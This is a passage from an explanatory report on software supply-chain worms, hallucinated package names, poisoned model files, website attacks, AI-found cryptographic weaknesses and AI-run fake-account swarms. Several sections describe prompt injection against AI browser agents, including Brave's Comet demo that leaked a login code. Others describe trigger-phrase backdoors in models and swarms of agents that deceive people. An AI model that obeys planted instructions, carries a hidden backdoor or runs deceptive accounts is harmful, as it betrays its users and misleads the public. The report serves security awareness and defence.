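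Trusted Publishing itself had a flaw, because it identified a repository by its name instead of the permanent number GitHub gives it. Suppose Mira changed her GitHub username and forgot to update her npm settings. A stranger who took her old username and created a repository with the old name could have published new versions of her package without stealing anything. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

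The affected packages had about 10 million combined all-time downloads, fewer than keyv gets in half a day, so this was a modest danger in practice. It matters more as an example of how such systems fail. GitHub had built Trusted Publishing so that stolen passwords would no longer be a weak point, and npm had spent a year urging maintainers to switch to it.

### Why Maven Central is harder for a worm

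Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has long had stricter rules than npm. Some of those rules help much more than others against a registry worm.

The verified part of a package's name, called its namespace, stops a stranger from publishing under a bank's name, but not someone who has stolen the bank's publishing credential.

When a registry requires publishers to sign releases with their own keys, an attacker who steals only a password can't sign as the publisher. But automated release systems often store the signing key next to the password, so a worm that steals one will probably find the other. Signatures also protect only the people who check them.

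**Maven Central releases can't be altered.** An attacker can't replace version 2.4.1 with a poisoned 2.4.1, so everyone already using that version is safe from that attack. npm doesn't allow people to reuse a version number either, and neither rule stops a registry worm, because it publishes new versions.

**Fixed version numbers** are a habit of Java programmers more than a rule of the registry, and they probably do the most to slow a worm. A Java project usually specifies an exact version of a package, such as 2.4.1, and keeps getting that version until somebody edits its dependency list. If a project moves to the newest version once a month, at a random hour, the chance that it does so during the three hours when a poisoned version is available is 3 in 720, or about 0.4%. If 0.4% of the installs in the ChainDrop estimate had taken the newest version, rather than 5%, about 35,000 would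 have been poisoned instead of 420,000.

Java packages also don't have install scripts. Maven, the build tool that gave the registry its name, downloads a package without running it, so a hostile package's code runs only when the program or one of its tests uses the package. Add-ons for Maven are an exception, since they run during the build.

When programmers take weeks to update, very few will install a malicious version that is removed after three hours, which keeps a worm's reproduction number low. But the same delay also slows the spread of security patches. Java projects were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j, a tool that records what a program does, years after its maintainers patched a severe flaw in 2021.

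npm users can get much of this protection. A lock file fixes the versions, and Microsoft recommends a newer npm setting that ignores any version below a minimum age. Anyone who had waited a day on 4 August would have avoided nearly all of ChainDrop. Waiting works only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime, but security companies scan new packages without needing ordinary users to install them first.

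Maven Central's rules failed to keep out a poisoned package in November 2025. Java programmers who build websites also need JavaScript, so a service called mvnpm automatically repackages npm releases for Maven Central. During the second Shai-Hulud attack, it copied a poisoned version of a package from PostHog, a company that makes tools for measuring how people use websites. PostHog was not involved in the copying. The namespace and signature were valid, but they belonged to mvnpm, which had copied what was on npm.

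Maven Central removed the mirrored copies within about two days, and the damage was probably small because Maven doesn't run npm's install scripts. But other companies keep their own mirrors of npm and PyPI so that their builds don't stop when a registry is offline. A poisoned version can remain in those mirrors long after the registry has deleted it.

### Package names that AI models invent

A programmer who asks an AI model for code may get a line that fetches a package with a made-up name. If an attacker has registered that name, running the line installs whatever the attacker uploaded.

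Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI models invent package names when writing code in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, and almost 20% of the packages the code referenced did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When they repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker could therefore ask a popular model for code, note the names it makes up and register them.

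The models in that study are now old, and a coding agent that can search the registry is more likely to notice that a package doesn't exist. That check fails once an attacker has registered the name. In an earlier test, a researcher registered an empty package as huggingface-cli, a name that models often invented. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

AI agents also install many packages that nobody checks. A programmer who adds a dependency may at least look at its page and notice that it was published only the day before. Adebayo reports Bloom's finding that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer in a large company and close to 350 on a programmer's machine, not counting indirect dependencies. Bloom sells protection against malicious packages, but the figures are plausible given how much code agents now write.

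### Harmful files on model hubs

People download AI models from Hugging Face and similar hubs much as they download packages. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, which can't do anything on their own. But an older and still common file format called pickle can also contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code.

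A newer format, safetensors, stores only a model's numbers and some labels, so opening it doesn't run any code. Hugging Face also scans uploads, though attackers have found ways past the scanner. Unlike a poisoned npm package, a poisoned model spreads by itself only if somebody combines it with a worm.

A model in a safe format can still be dangerous. Someone could train it to write secure code but insert a flaw when a request contains a certain phrase. The file's fingerprint and signature would be valid, and a scanner would find nothing because the file contains no instructions. Researchers don't have a dependable way to search a model's numbers for such behaviour. In a crash, people could check whether their copy of a model matched the one its maker released, but not whether someone had tampered with it before release.

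### Criminals, North Korea and AI

Criminals and governments carried out most of these attacks by ordinary means. Published analyses of ChainDrop describe a fixed program that repeats the same steps everywhere, with no AI model making decisions. In May, more than two months before the attack, its operators registered web addresses and moved cryptocurrency to pay for the operation. The worm quits on computers set to Russian. Criminals in Russia and nearby countries often include this check to avoid trouble with the local police, but it is weak evidence of who was behind ChainDrop, since anyone could have kept or added it after TeamPCP published the source code.

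North Korea is the most active government in this area. Researchers at Google and Microsoft attributed the Axios attack to North Korean hackers. According to the maintainer, the hackers posed as the founder of a real company, sent an invitation to a convincing online workspace and then used a fake video meeting to get malware installed. The poisoned versions of Axios contained one extra dependency, as Mastra's did in June. Other North Korean groups have uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to npm and used fake job interviews to direct programmers to them. They mostly want cryptocurrency, so they have little reason to make the whole registry unusable.

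The name on a commit doesn't prove whether an AI was involved. In April, attackers who poisoned packages from the German software company SAP entered "claude" as the author of one commit, but StepSecurity found that the identity was false.

These attacks do involve AI tools, mainly as something to exploit. In August 2025, malware in the Nx packages used AI coding tools on victims' machines to search for credentials. The Tensorlake worm stole the settings of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools. Like Miasma, the Tensorlake worm and ChainDrop also added files to projects that could restart them through Claude Code or VS Code. In the version of ChainDrop that Unit 42 examined, the Claude Code route didn't work because the attackers had made a mistake.

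An AI model could make a registry worm worse by taking over two tasks that people now do, the first of which is launching the worm. ChainDrop's attackers compromised one important maintainer, and npm's staff could concentrate on 11 packages before turning to the rest. AI agents could research and deceive many maintainers at once, starting dozens of worms in the same hour.

The other is the worm's code. ChainDrop put the same malicious files, or close copies of them, into hundreds of packages, so once researchers had examined one package, they could search the registry for the others. Security companies could therefore publish nearly complete lists on the same day. The Toronto experiment showed that even a small model can adapt an attack to each target. If a worm rewrote itself to look like each package's normal code, researchers would have no common fingerprint to search for and would have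 to examine every new version separately. Completing a list of poisoned packages might then take weeks, and until it was finished, programmers couldn't assume that an unlisted package was safe.

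## Unsafe websites and weakened encryption

Anyone who opens a web page runs other people's code. The browser downloads small programs from the site, and often from several other companies, and runs them immediately. Browsers isolate these programs from the rest of the computer fairly well, so attackers usually have to get the visitor to type a password, approve a payment or install something.

### Four ways a site becomes unsafe

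Attackers can imitate a website at their own web address. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted about 1.1 million phishing sites in the second quarter of 2025. A careful visitor can spot most imitations by reading the address.

In 2026, attackers got around that check by posing as Apple Support on claude.ai, the real website of Anthropic's Claude, where users can publish conversations as pages. The Next Web describes how the attackers published fake conversations that told Mac programmers to paste a command into Terminal, the program for typing instructions to a Mac. They then bought Google ads for searches such as "Claude Code on Mac" to lead people to those pages. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 2,000 victims, mainly in Asia and the Pacific. Anthropic later closed the attackers' accounts and took the fake conversations offline.

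Breaking into the real site is harder but can pay far more. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose staff approved transfers through a website called Safe. The hackers had compromised a Safe programmer's computer and used it to change the site's code. Bybit's staff saw an ordinary transfer on screen while they approved a different one. The altered code did not affect Safe's other customers, and the hackers removed it two minutes after the theft.

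A site can also be unsafe because it loads hostile code from somewhere else. More than 100,000 websites loaded Polyfill, a free script that helped old browsers display newer pages. In February 2024 a company bought the web address that served it, and in June the security firm Sansec found that the script was sending some phone users to scam sites. A website can normally list the fingerprint of a script it expects, so that browsers refuse an altered one. That didn't work for Polyfill because it sent different code to each kind of browser and so had no single fingerprint.

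Finally, a visitor can type the right address and still reach the wrong server. Browsers look up a site's numerical address in a worldwide directory, the domain name system, and network companies then pass the traffic along. Attackers can tamper with either step. In August 2022, attackers diverted traffic meant for a server belonging to Celer, a service for moving cryptocurrency. Coinbase counted 32 victims, who lost about $235,000.

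The browser's padlock shows that the connection is encrypted and that the server holds a valid certificate for the address in the address bar, so it helps in only one of these situations.

| What has gone wrong | Address the visitor sees | Does the padlock reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site is an imitation | Usually a slightly different one | No, because the imitation has a valid certificate for its own address |
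| Attackers have broken into the real site | The right one | No |
| The site loads poisoned code from elsewhere | The right one | No, because that code also arrives over a valid connection |
| The visitor has reached the wrong server | The right one | Yes, unless the impostor has a certificate for that address |

Celer's attackers did have a certificate. They had diverted traffic for the address to themselves, which let them pass the certificate authority's check that they controlled it. Authorities now have to make this check from several places on the internet, so attackers would need to divert traffic from all of them.

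Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a plainer icon in 2023. In an earlier Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant.

### Instructions that only an AI agent reads

A web page that is harmless to people can contain hidden instructions that mislead an AI agent. Web pages include text that browsers don't display, such as programmers' comments and descriptions of images, and an author can also hide text by making it white on a white background. An agent often reads the page's underlying text, including the hidden words, so attackers can use web pages for the same kind of prompt injection they use against coding agents.

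Suppose someone asks an agent to compare prices for printer ink, and one shop's page contains a hidden instruction for agents to send the customer's saved addresses to the shop. A person would see only the prices. If the agent obeyed, it would be using its owner's accounts, so the theft would look like normal activity. A site can also recognise agents and send them a different page from the one it shows people.

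Attackers can also plant instructions on sites they don't own. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave hid instructions in a comment on Reddit, the discussion site. When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise the page, the browser looked up the user's email address, fetched a login code from their inbox and posted both as a reply. Brave did this as a demonstration and reported it to Perplexity.

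Defences have improved since then. In Anthropic's tests that month, hidden instructions succeeded against its browser agent 23.6% of the time, and 11.2% of the time with added safeguards. By November 2025 the rate was about 1% for a newer model in a different test. But if that rate held in ordinary use, a hostile page that 50,000 agents read would still take over about 500 of them. Agents are safest when they ask their owners before paying, sending or deleting anything, but this also makes them less useful.

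### What a forger could do

All these dangers exist even when encryption works. Weaker encryption would be worse because websites, apps and package registries rely on the same few mathematical methods to protect secrets and check signatures.

One of them is RSA, the method in the earlier example with 33 and 7. It fails if someone can factor very large numbers. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. Much of the internet has moved from RSA to elliptic curves, which need smaller keys.

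An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get another. One tiny curve has 19 points, including an extra one the addition rule needs, called the point at infinity. On this curve, adding (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), and adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6). Counting (5, 1) as the first point in this sequence, the seventh is (0, 6), so a secret key of 7 has the public key (0, 6).

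An attacker who knows only the starting point and (0, 6) can step through the sequence until they reach (0, 6), which takes moments on a curve this small. The owner of a large secret key has a shortcut, because adding a point to itself doubles the count. To reach the seventh point, the owner can go from 1 to 2, 3, 6 and 7. On P-256, a widely used curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, the owner needs at most a few hundred additions to calculate the public key, while the best published attack on ordinary computers needs around 2¹²⁸ to find the secret key.

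A curve can become much weaker and still be expensive to attack. A billion computers that each perform a billion additions a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2¹²⁸ additions. If a new method cut the work to 2⁸⁰ additions, they would need two weeks. Cryptographers would then call the curve broken, although hardly anyone could afford the attack.

A forger who recovered a website's secret key could pose as that website. With a certificate authority's key, they could issue certificates for any address, so browsers would show the padlock even when connected to the wrong server. With a software company's signing key, they could sign a malicious update that every customer's device would accept.

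A forged certificate would still be of little use until traffic reached the forger's server, and an update with a forged signature would still have to reach people's devices through an app store, a download site or a network the forger controls. Governments and internet providers are better placed to arrange this than ordinary criminals.

Old signatures would also become somewhat less reliable. Mira, who maintains the date-formatting package, might find a file dated 2024 with her valid signature. If others could forge her signature, she couldn't tell from the file alone whether she had signed it then or someone else had signed it last week.

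An AI model had already broken a signature scheme that nobody was using in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the result. The attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether the attack recovers keys and signs messages they choose.

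### What AI systems found in autumn 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on lattices, which are used in the methods meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. A lattice is a regular grid of points. The new methods use lattices with hundreds of dimensions, where finding the point nearest to a given spot is extremely hard. To keep keys small, the two main US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use "structured" lattices, which have a repeating pattern that the attack exploits.

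The attack has no practical use yet. It beats existing methods only when keys are much larger than today's, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). SMBlog estimates that it would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack would take far more computing power than attacks that are already impractical. In its own assessment, the panel said it expected the attack to improve and advised people to adopt the new standards.

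A more serious warning followed two days later, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately urged the people who run classified and military networks to switch quickly to quantum-resistant cryptography, and eight technology companies backed the advice the same day.

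Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

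The news site Axios reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Which method is in trouble

None of the official statements names the weakened method. In the best-known attempt to identify it, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concludes that elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but did not list RSA. It also credited AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum hardware, which suggests that the attack runs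 on ordinary computers.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on moving large systems to new encryption, was less sure. The NSA's older guidance already preferred the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

Later evidence mostly favours Valsorda. On 3 December, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google didn't explain why it had chosen that curve. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, The New York Times then reported that the discovery concerned a weaker version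 of elliptic-curve cryptography and needed no quantum computer. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced the finding in November.

RSA is probably safer, at least with long keys. SMBlog infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI has made no progress on factoring. But the researchers had briefed the internet company Cloudflare, and its head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Short RSA keys were already weak. In 2020, researchers factored an RSA number of 829 binary digits, using computing equivalent to about 2,700 years on one processor core. US standards had ruled out keys of 1,024 binary digits for new signatures after 2013, so short keys mainly endanger old equipment still in use.

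Nobody outside a small group knows how much the attack would cost, and the cost determines how urgent the problem is. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could mean the attack is barely practical and few organisations could pay for it. This fits VandeHei's report that the labs would need a great deal of computing power. An attacker who could afford it would probably start with a certificate authority or a large software company, because breaking one of their keys would let the attacker impersonate many websites or sign software that many devices trust.

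### A week of rumours

People reacted before they knew the details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which use elliptic curves to prove ownership, plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Officials and companies issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm people. One US official said that bank accounts were not being drained.

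This was a mild version of the uncertainty a crash would bring. Every signature was as valid as it had been a week earlier, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But people who wanted to know whether their own systems were affected had to rely on hints. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, had named no algorithms. NIST said it was confident in the new standards, but it seemed to be referring only to the published lattice work. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade and cause outages that a planned upgrade would have avoided.

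There is a reasonable case for secrecy. A published attack would help criminals long before most companies could respond, and US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause this research, though VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did. Soghoian cites a later Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and proposed rules for any that continued, including security clearances.

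A pause wouldn't remove the weaknesses, however. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding them too. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly defenders can change methods, and they have been slow in the past.

### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Companies had been preparing for years to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a large enough quantum computer would break both. NIST published the first finished replacements in 2024. They rely on different mathematics, so moving to them also protects against attacks based on the new findings about elliptic curves.

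Several deadlines now apply. The first is for US national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). President Trump set most of the others, for the US government, in a June order.

| Deadline | What should happen by then |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for US national security systems has to support the new methods |
| Mid-2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems |
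| 2029 | Google's recommended date for everyone |
| 2030 | The US government's most important systems exchange keys with the new methods |
| 2031 | Those systems also use the new signatures; Britain wants the most important work finished by 1 January |
| 2035 | US agencies finish the rest |

These dates may soon change. NIST announced on 3 December that it would bring forward its schedule for retiring the old methods, according to Soghoian.

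Someone can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once an attack exists, so changing the encryption method next year won't protect this year's messages. This matters a lot for state secrets and very little for most shopping. Recording a connection doesn't help anyone impersonate a website later, so engineers used to treat replacing the signatures that prove a website's identity as less urgent. An attack that works on ordinary computers removes the extra time they had to replace them.

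Browsers can stop accepting a type of key fairly quickly. An intermediate authority usually signs a website's certificate, and a root authority that the browser already trusts signs the intermediate's certificate. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject this chain of certificates if either authority's key uses P-256, and will show visitors a full-page warning, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

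About one in four unexpired certificates comes from an authority with such a key. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline. Most website owners will get a new one at their next renewal without noticing. The rule doesn't yet cover the website's own key, so a forger could still target P-256 websites one at a time.

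Chrome's change is only a stopgap, since authorities can switch to RSA or the larger P-384, both of which a quantum computer would also break. One obstacle to going further is the size of quantum-resistant signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and opening a secure website involves several signatures. Google plans to use Merkle tree certificates, in which an authority signs a large batch at once and each website uses a short list of fingerprints to prove that it belongs to the batch. For a batch of a million certificates, the list has about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

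### Old devices and keys that last for decades

A device has to receive the new key and stop trusting the old one, and the second step is harder. Hurst explains that if a forger can make certificates under an old root, every device that still accepts that root is exposed, even if it also accepts the replacement. Valsorda makes the same point about logins and signatures, which become secure only when no vulnerable root is left.

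Website certificates last for months, but root certificates often last for 20 years or more. Manufacturers build some root certificates into equipment, along with the method for checking updates, and changing that method may mean replacing the circuit board. Hurst therefore advises buyers to ask manufacturers now how they would change the method. Otherwise, a machine bought in 2026 may still accept P-256 signatures in 2046.

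If a device can switch to a new key, its maker usually has to send that key in an update signed with the old one. This works well while only the maker can sign updates. An attacker who could forge the maker's signature could send their own update first and lock the maker out, so makers need to finish the switch before forgery becomes practical.

Earlier migrations give little reason to expect that they will. The US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC by December 2009. DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's directory of addresses, which makes it harder to send visitors to the wrong server. The agencies already had instructions and a trial system. Nearly 17 years after that deadline, Hurst notes, NIST can still find federal web addresses without those signatures.

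### Fewer sites to check against

AI is also weakening the web in a slower way, without any attack. Many websites fund their work through advertising or subscriptions, so they need visitors. When a search engine or chatbot answers a question using a site's information, the reader has less reason to visit the site.

The Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. If the summaries caused the whole difference, a site that used to get 15,000 visits from such searches would now get about 8,000. Some of the gap probably arises because summaries appear more often for simple questions, where people might not have clicked a result anyway.

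In *AI and the Collapse of the www* (2026), the economist Alex Chan models what might follow. In the model, an AI company may send too few readers back to the sites it depends on, because it doesn't bear the full cost when those sites stop producing information. Past a certain point, information that is expensive to produce no longer earns enough to fund its replacement. If each year's income paid for only 90% of the previous year's work, about 35% of it would be left after ten years.

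The decline can also reinforce itself. Search engines rank sites partly by how visitors behave, so fewer visits make ordinary search worse, which leads more people to turn to AI answers. Chan's model produces this result even when the answers are accurate and the users are rational, so better chatbots alone wouldn't fix it. The paper's remedies include paying sites for the visits they lose and giving extra support to sites on topics that much other information depends on. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how close the web is to that point.

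Someone who receives an alarming message about a bank or a software update can check it against a news site, a specialist's blog or a hobbyists' forum. If those sites close, more people will rely on a few AI companies to check such messages, and those companies' models will have fewer independent sources to draw on. Some of the remaining sites will also become less safe. An owner who can't afford to maintain a site may stop installing patches or sell the address, and the buyer can then send malicious code to everyone who still trusts that address, as happened with Polyfill.

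## Fake accounts and the loss of knowing who is human

People who are unsure about a website or an update often check what others say about it. A hundred complaints on a forum are good evidence that an update breaks phones if a hundred different people wrote them. One operator can now run all hundred accounts and use an AI model to write in a different voice for each.

### What a fake account costs

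An operator needs four things for an account that other users will take seriously:

- a phone number, because most platforms text a code to new users
- a network address, because platforms notice when thousands of people sign up from one connection
- a history, such as old posts, followers and a completed profile
- something to say, including replies to anyone who answers.

The first two are for sale. SIM farms use thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes, which they sell in bulk, often with a service that sends the buyer's traffic through mobile networks. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, described in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), tracks the daily price of a code on more than 500 platforms. The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

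| Type of account | Average price of one code | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, all platforms | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| US, all platforms | $0.26 | $26,000 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $493,000 |
| X, all countries | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $102,000 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large provider worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, 100,000 working accounts would cost about $124,000 at the lower rate and $29,000 at the higher one. Much of the difference comes from cheap virtual phone numbers, which many platforms have learned to block.

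A criminal gang could afford those sums, and the writing used to cost more. Suppose a worker can write 200 believable posts a day for $20. If each of the 100,000 accounts posts once a day, the operator needs 500 workers, who cost $10,000 a day in total. By the third day, their wages exceed the price of the US accounts. A model that wrote each post for a tenth of a cent would do the same work for $100 a day. Older market prices also suggest that writing was expensive. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, €10 buys 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments, which makes a comment 50 times as expensive as a like.

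AI also makes it easier to give a fake account a history. An agent can chat about football for a year before its operator needs the account, although the account still takes a year to age. AI does little to help operators get phone numbers, which is why the Cambridge team sees SIM cards as the best place to intervene. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

Strict national rules help some platforms more than others. In the month before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show a user's phone number, so operators have to buy local numbers. The study found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where most readers can't tell that an account comes from abroad.

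### From copied messages to separate characters

*IO Factory* (2026) notes that older bots were repetitive and bad at conversation. Platforms caught many of them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people instead, but they reached few new readers. In its 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

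Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI removes many of those limits. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while wording their messages differently, adjust to how people respond, need little supervision and can work across platforms.

Suppose an operator wants people to avoid a security update. One account belongs to a "nurse" who has complained about night shifts for months and remembers who sympathised. She writes that the update froze her phone. On another forum, a "student" asks whether anyone else has had trouble. When a real user replies that the update works fine, the agent asks which phone they have, then says the problem affects only older models. If that claim gets more replies, the other accounts start making it too. Each message is worded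 differently, so a search for copied text finds nothing.

Much of the Science article is a forecast that presents the harms as conditional. Some early cases exist. The University of Cambridge mentions a botnet of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Real campaigns will often mix agents with human managers and local writers, so *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring how swarm-like a campaign is instead of classifying it as a swarm or not. Ordinary fraudsters also seem to discuss AI rarely. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found AI terms in only 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments, though people can use a tool without discussing it.

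### Whether people can spot them

Careful reading doesn't help much in telling whether a human wrote a text. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people about news texts by humans and six AI models. The participants couldn't reliably tell the human texts from the AI ones, even when the model was small enough to run on a good laptop.

People do somewhat better when they can watch an account for several days. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots. The bots promoted four views, such as support for a wealth tax. In training, they gained points for winning followers and shifting opinion, and lost points when the network's detector suspended one of them. Of the 225 people recruited,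 86 took an active part. Each day, the participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots.

The researchers scored the reports on a scale where 1 means finding every bot and accusing no humans. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and other participants only 0.15. People aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger people 0.34, but the older group had only 25 people. Combining people's reports with an AI detector worked better than using either alone.

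*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recommends that platforms rely mainly on how an account behaves, because clues in its writing will fade as models improve. This should catch hastily made accounts, but it will work less well against the "nurse" account, whose operator has kept it behaving ordinarily for months.

### How much of the internet is automated

By mid-2026, bots were making more web requests than people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June. The French technology company Thales put the figure at 53% in its 2026 report, but said bots overtook people in 2023. No company sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to count bot traffic.

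Neither figure shows that most people online are fake. A crawler that fetches 10,000 pages for a search engine or an AI company counts as much as 1,000 people who each open ten, though it posts nothing. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about 80-fold (7,851%) in a year, but crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. The counts also miss agents that imitate a person's browser well, and detectors sometimes mistake people for bots.

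Figures for what people and bots publish are patchier. *Dream machine* (2026) cites the music service Deezer, which said in April that AI-generated tracks were 44% of its new uploads. This figure doesn't measure how many people listen to those tracks.

Much online activity mixes humans and bots. The journalist Jason Koebler, quoted in Willison (2026), prefers the term "Zombie Internet" for this mixture, in which people write with AI, argue with bots and send agents to talk to other people. A maintainer who uses AI to polish a real security warning may sound just like a bot.

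### Moltbook and the people posing as bots

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, has the opposite problem, because outsiders can't tell which of its bots are really people. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, the same free software as the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer. Within days they appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

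*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz soon found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. A Wiz researcher said he could register a million more in minutes. Anyone who found a key in the site's code could also get into its database and impersonate a popular agent or rewrite that agent's posts.

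*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to estimate which agents acted by themselves. OpenClaw agents normally wake at regular intervals of four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.17.

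Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests they ran by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests people were prompting them, and the rest were unclear. Li traced six viral phenomena to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

Irregular timing is weak evidence about any one agent, since a faulty computer could also cause it. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, gives the method some support. Irregular posters came back first, as one would expect if people were actively running them, and made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even the regular agents follow personality files that people write.

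Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Some of the most widely shared screenshots of the site showed posts that had never appeared there. During a crash, one person could set off a panic by faking a similar screenshot of agents "planning" their next attack.

### Changing minds and prompting action

The best evidence against the gloomier forecasts comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 people use a new chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

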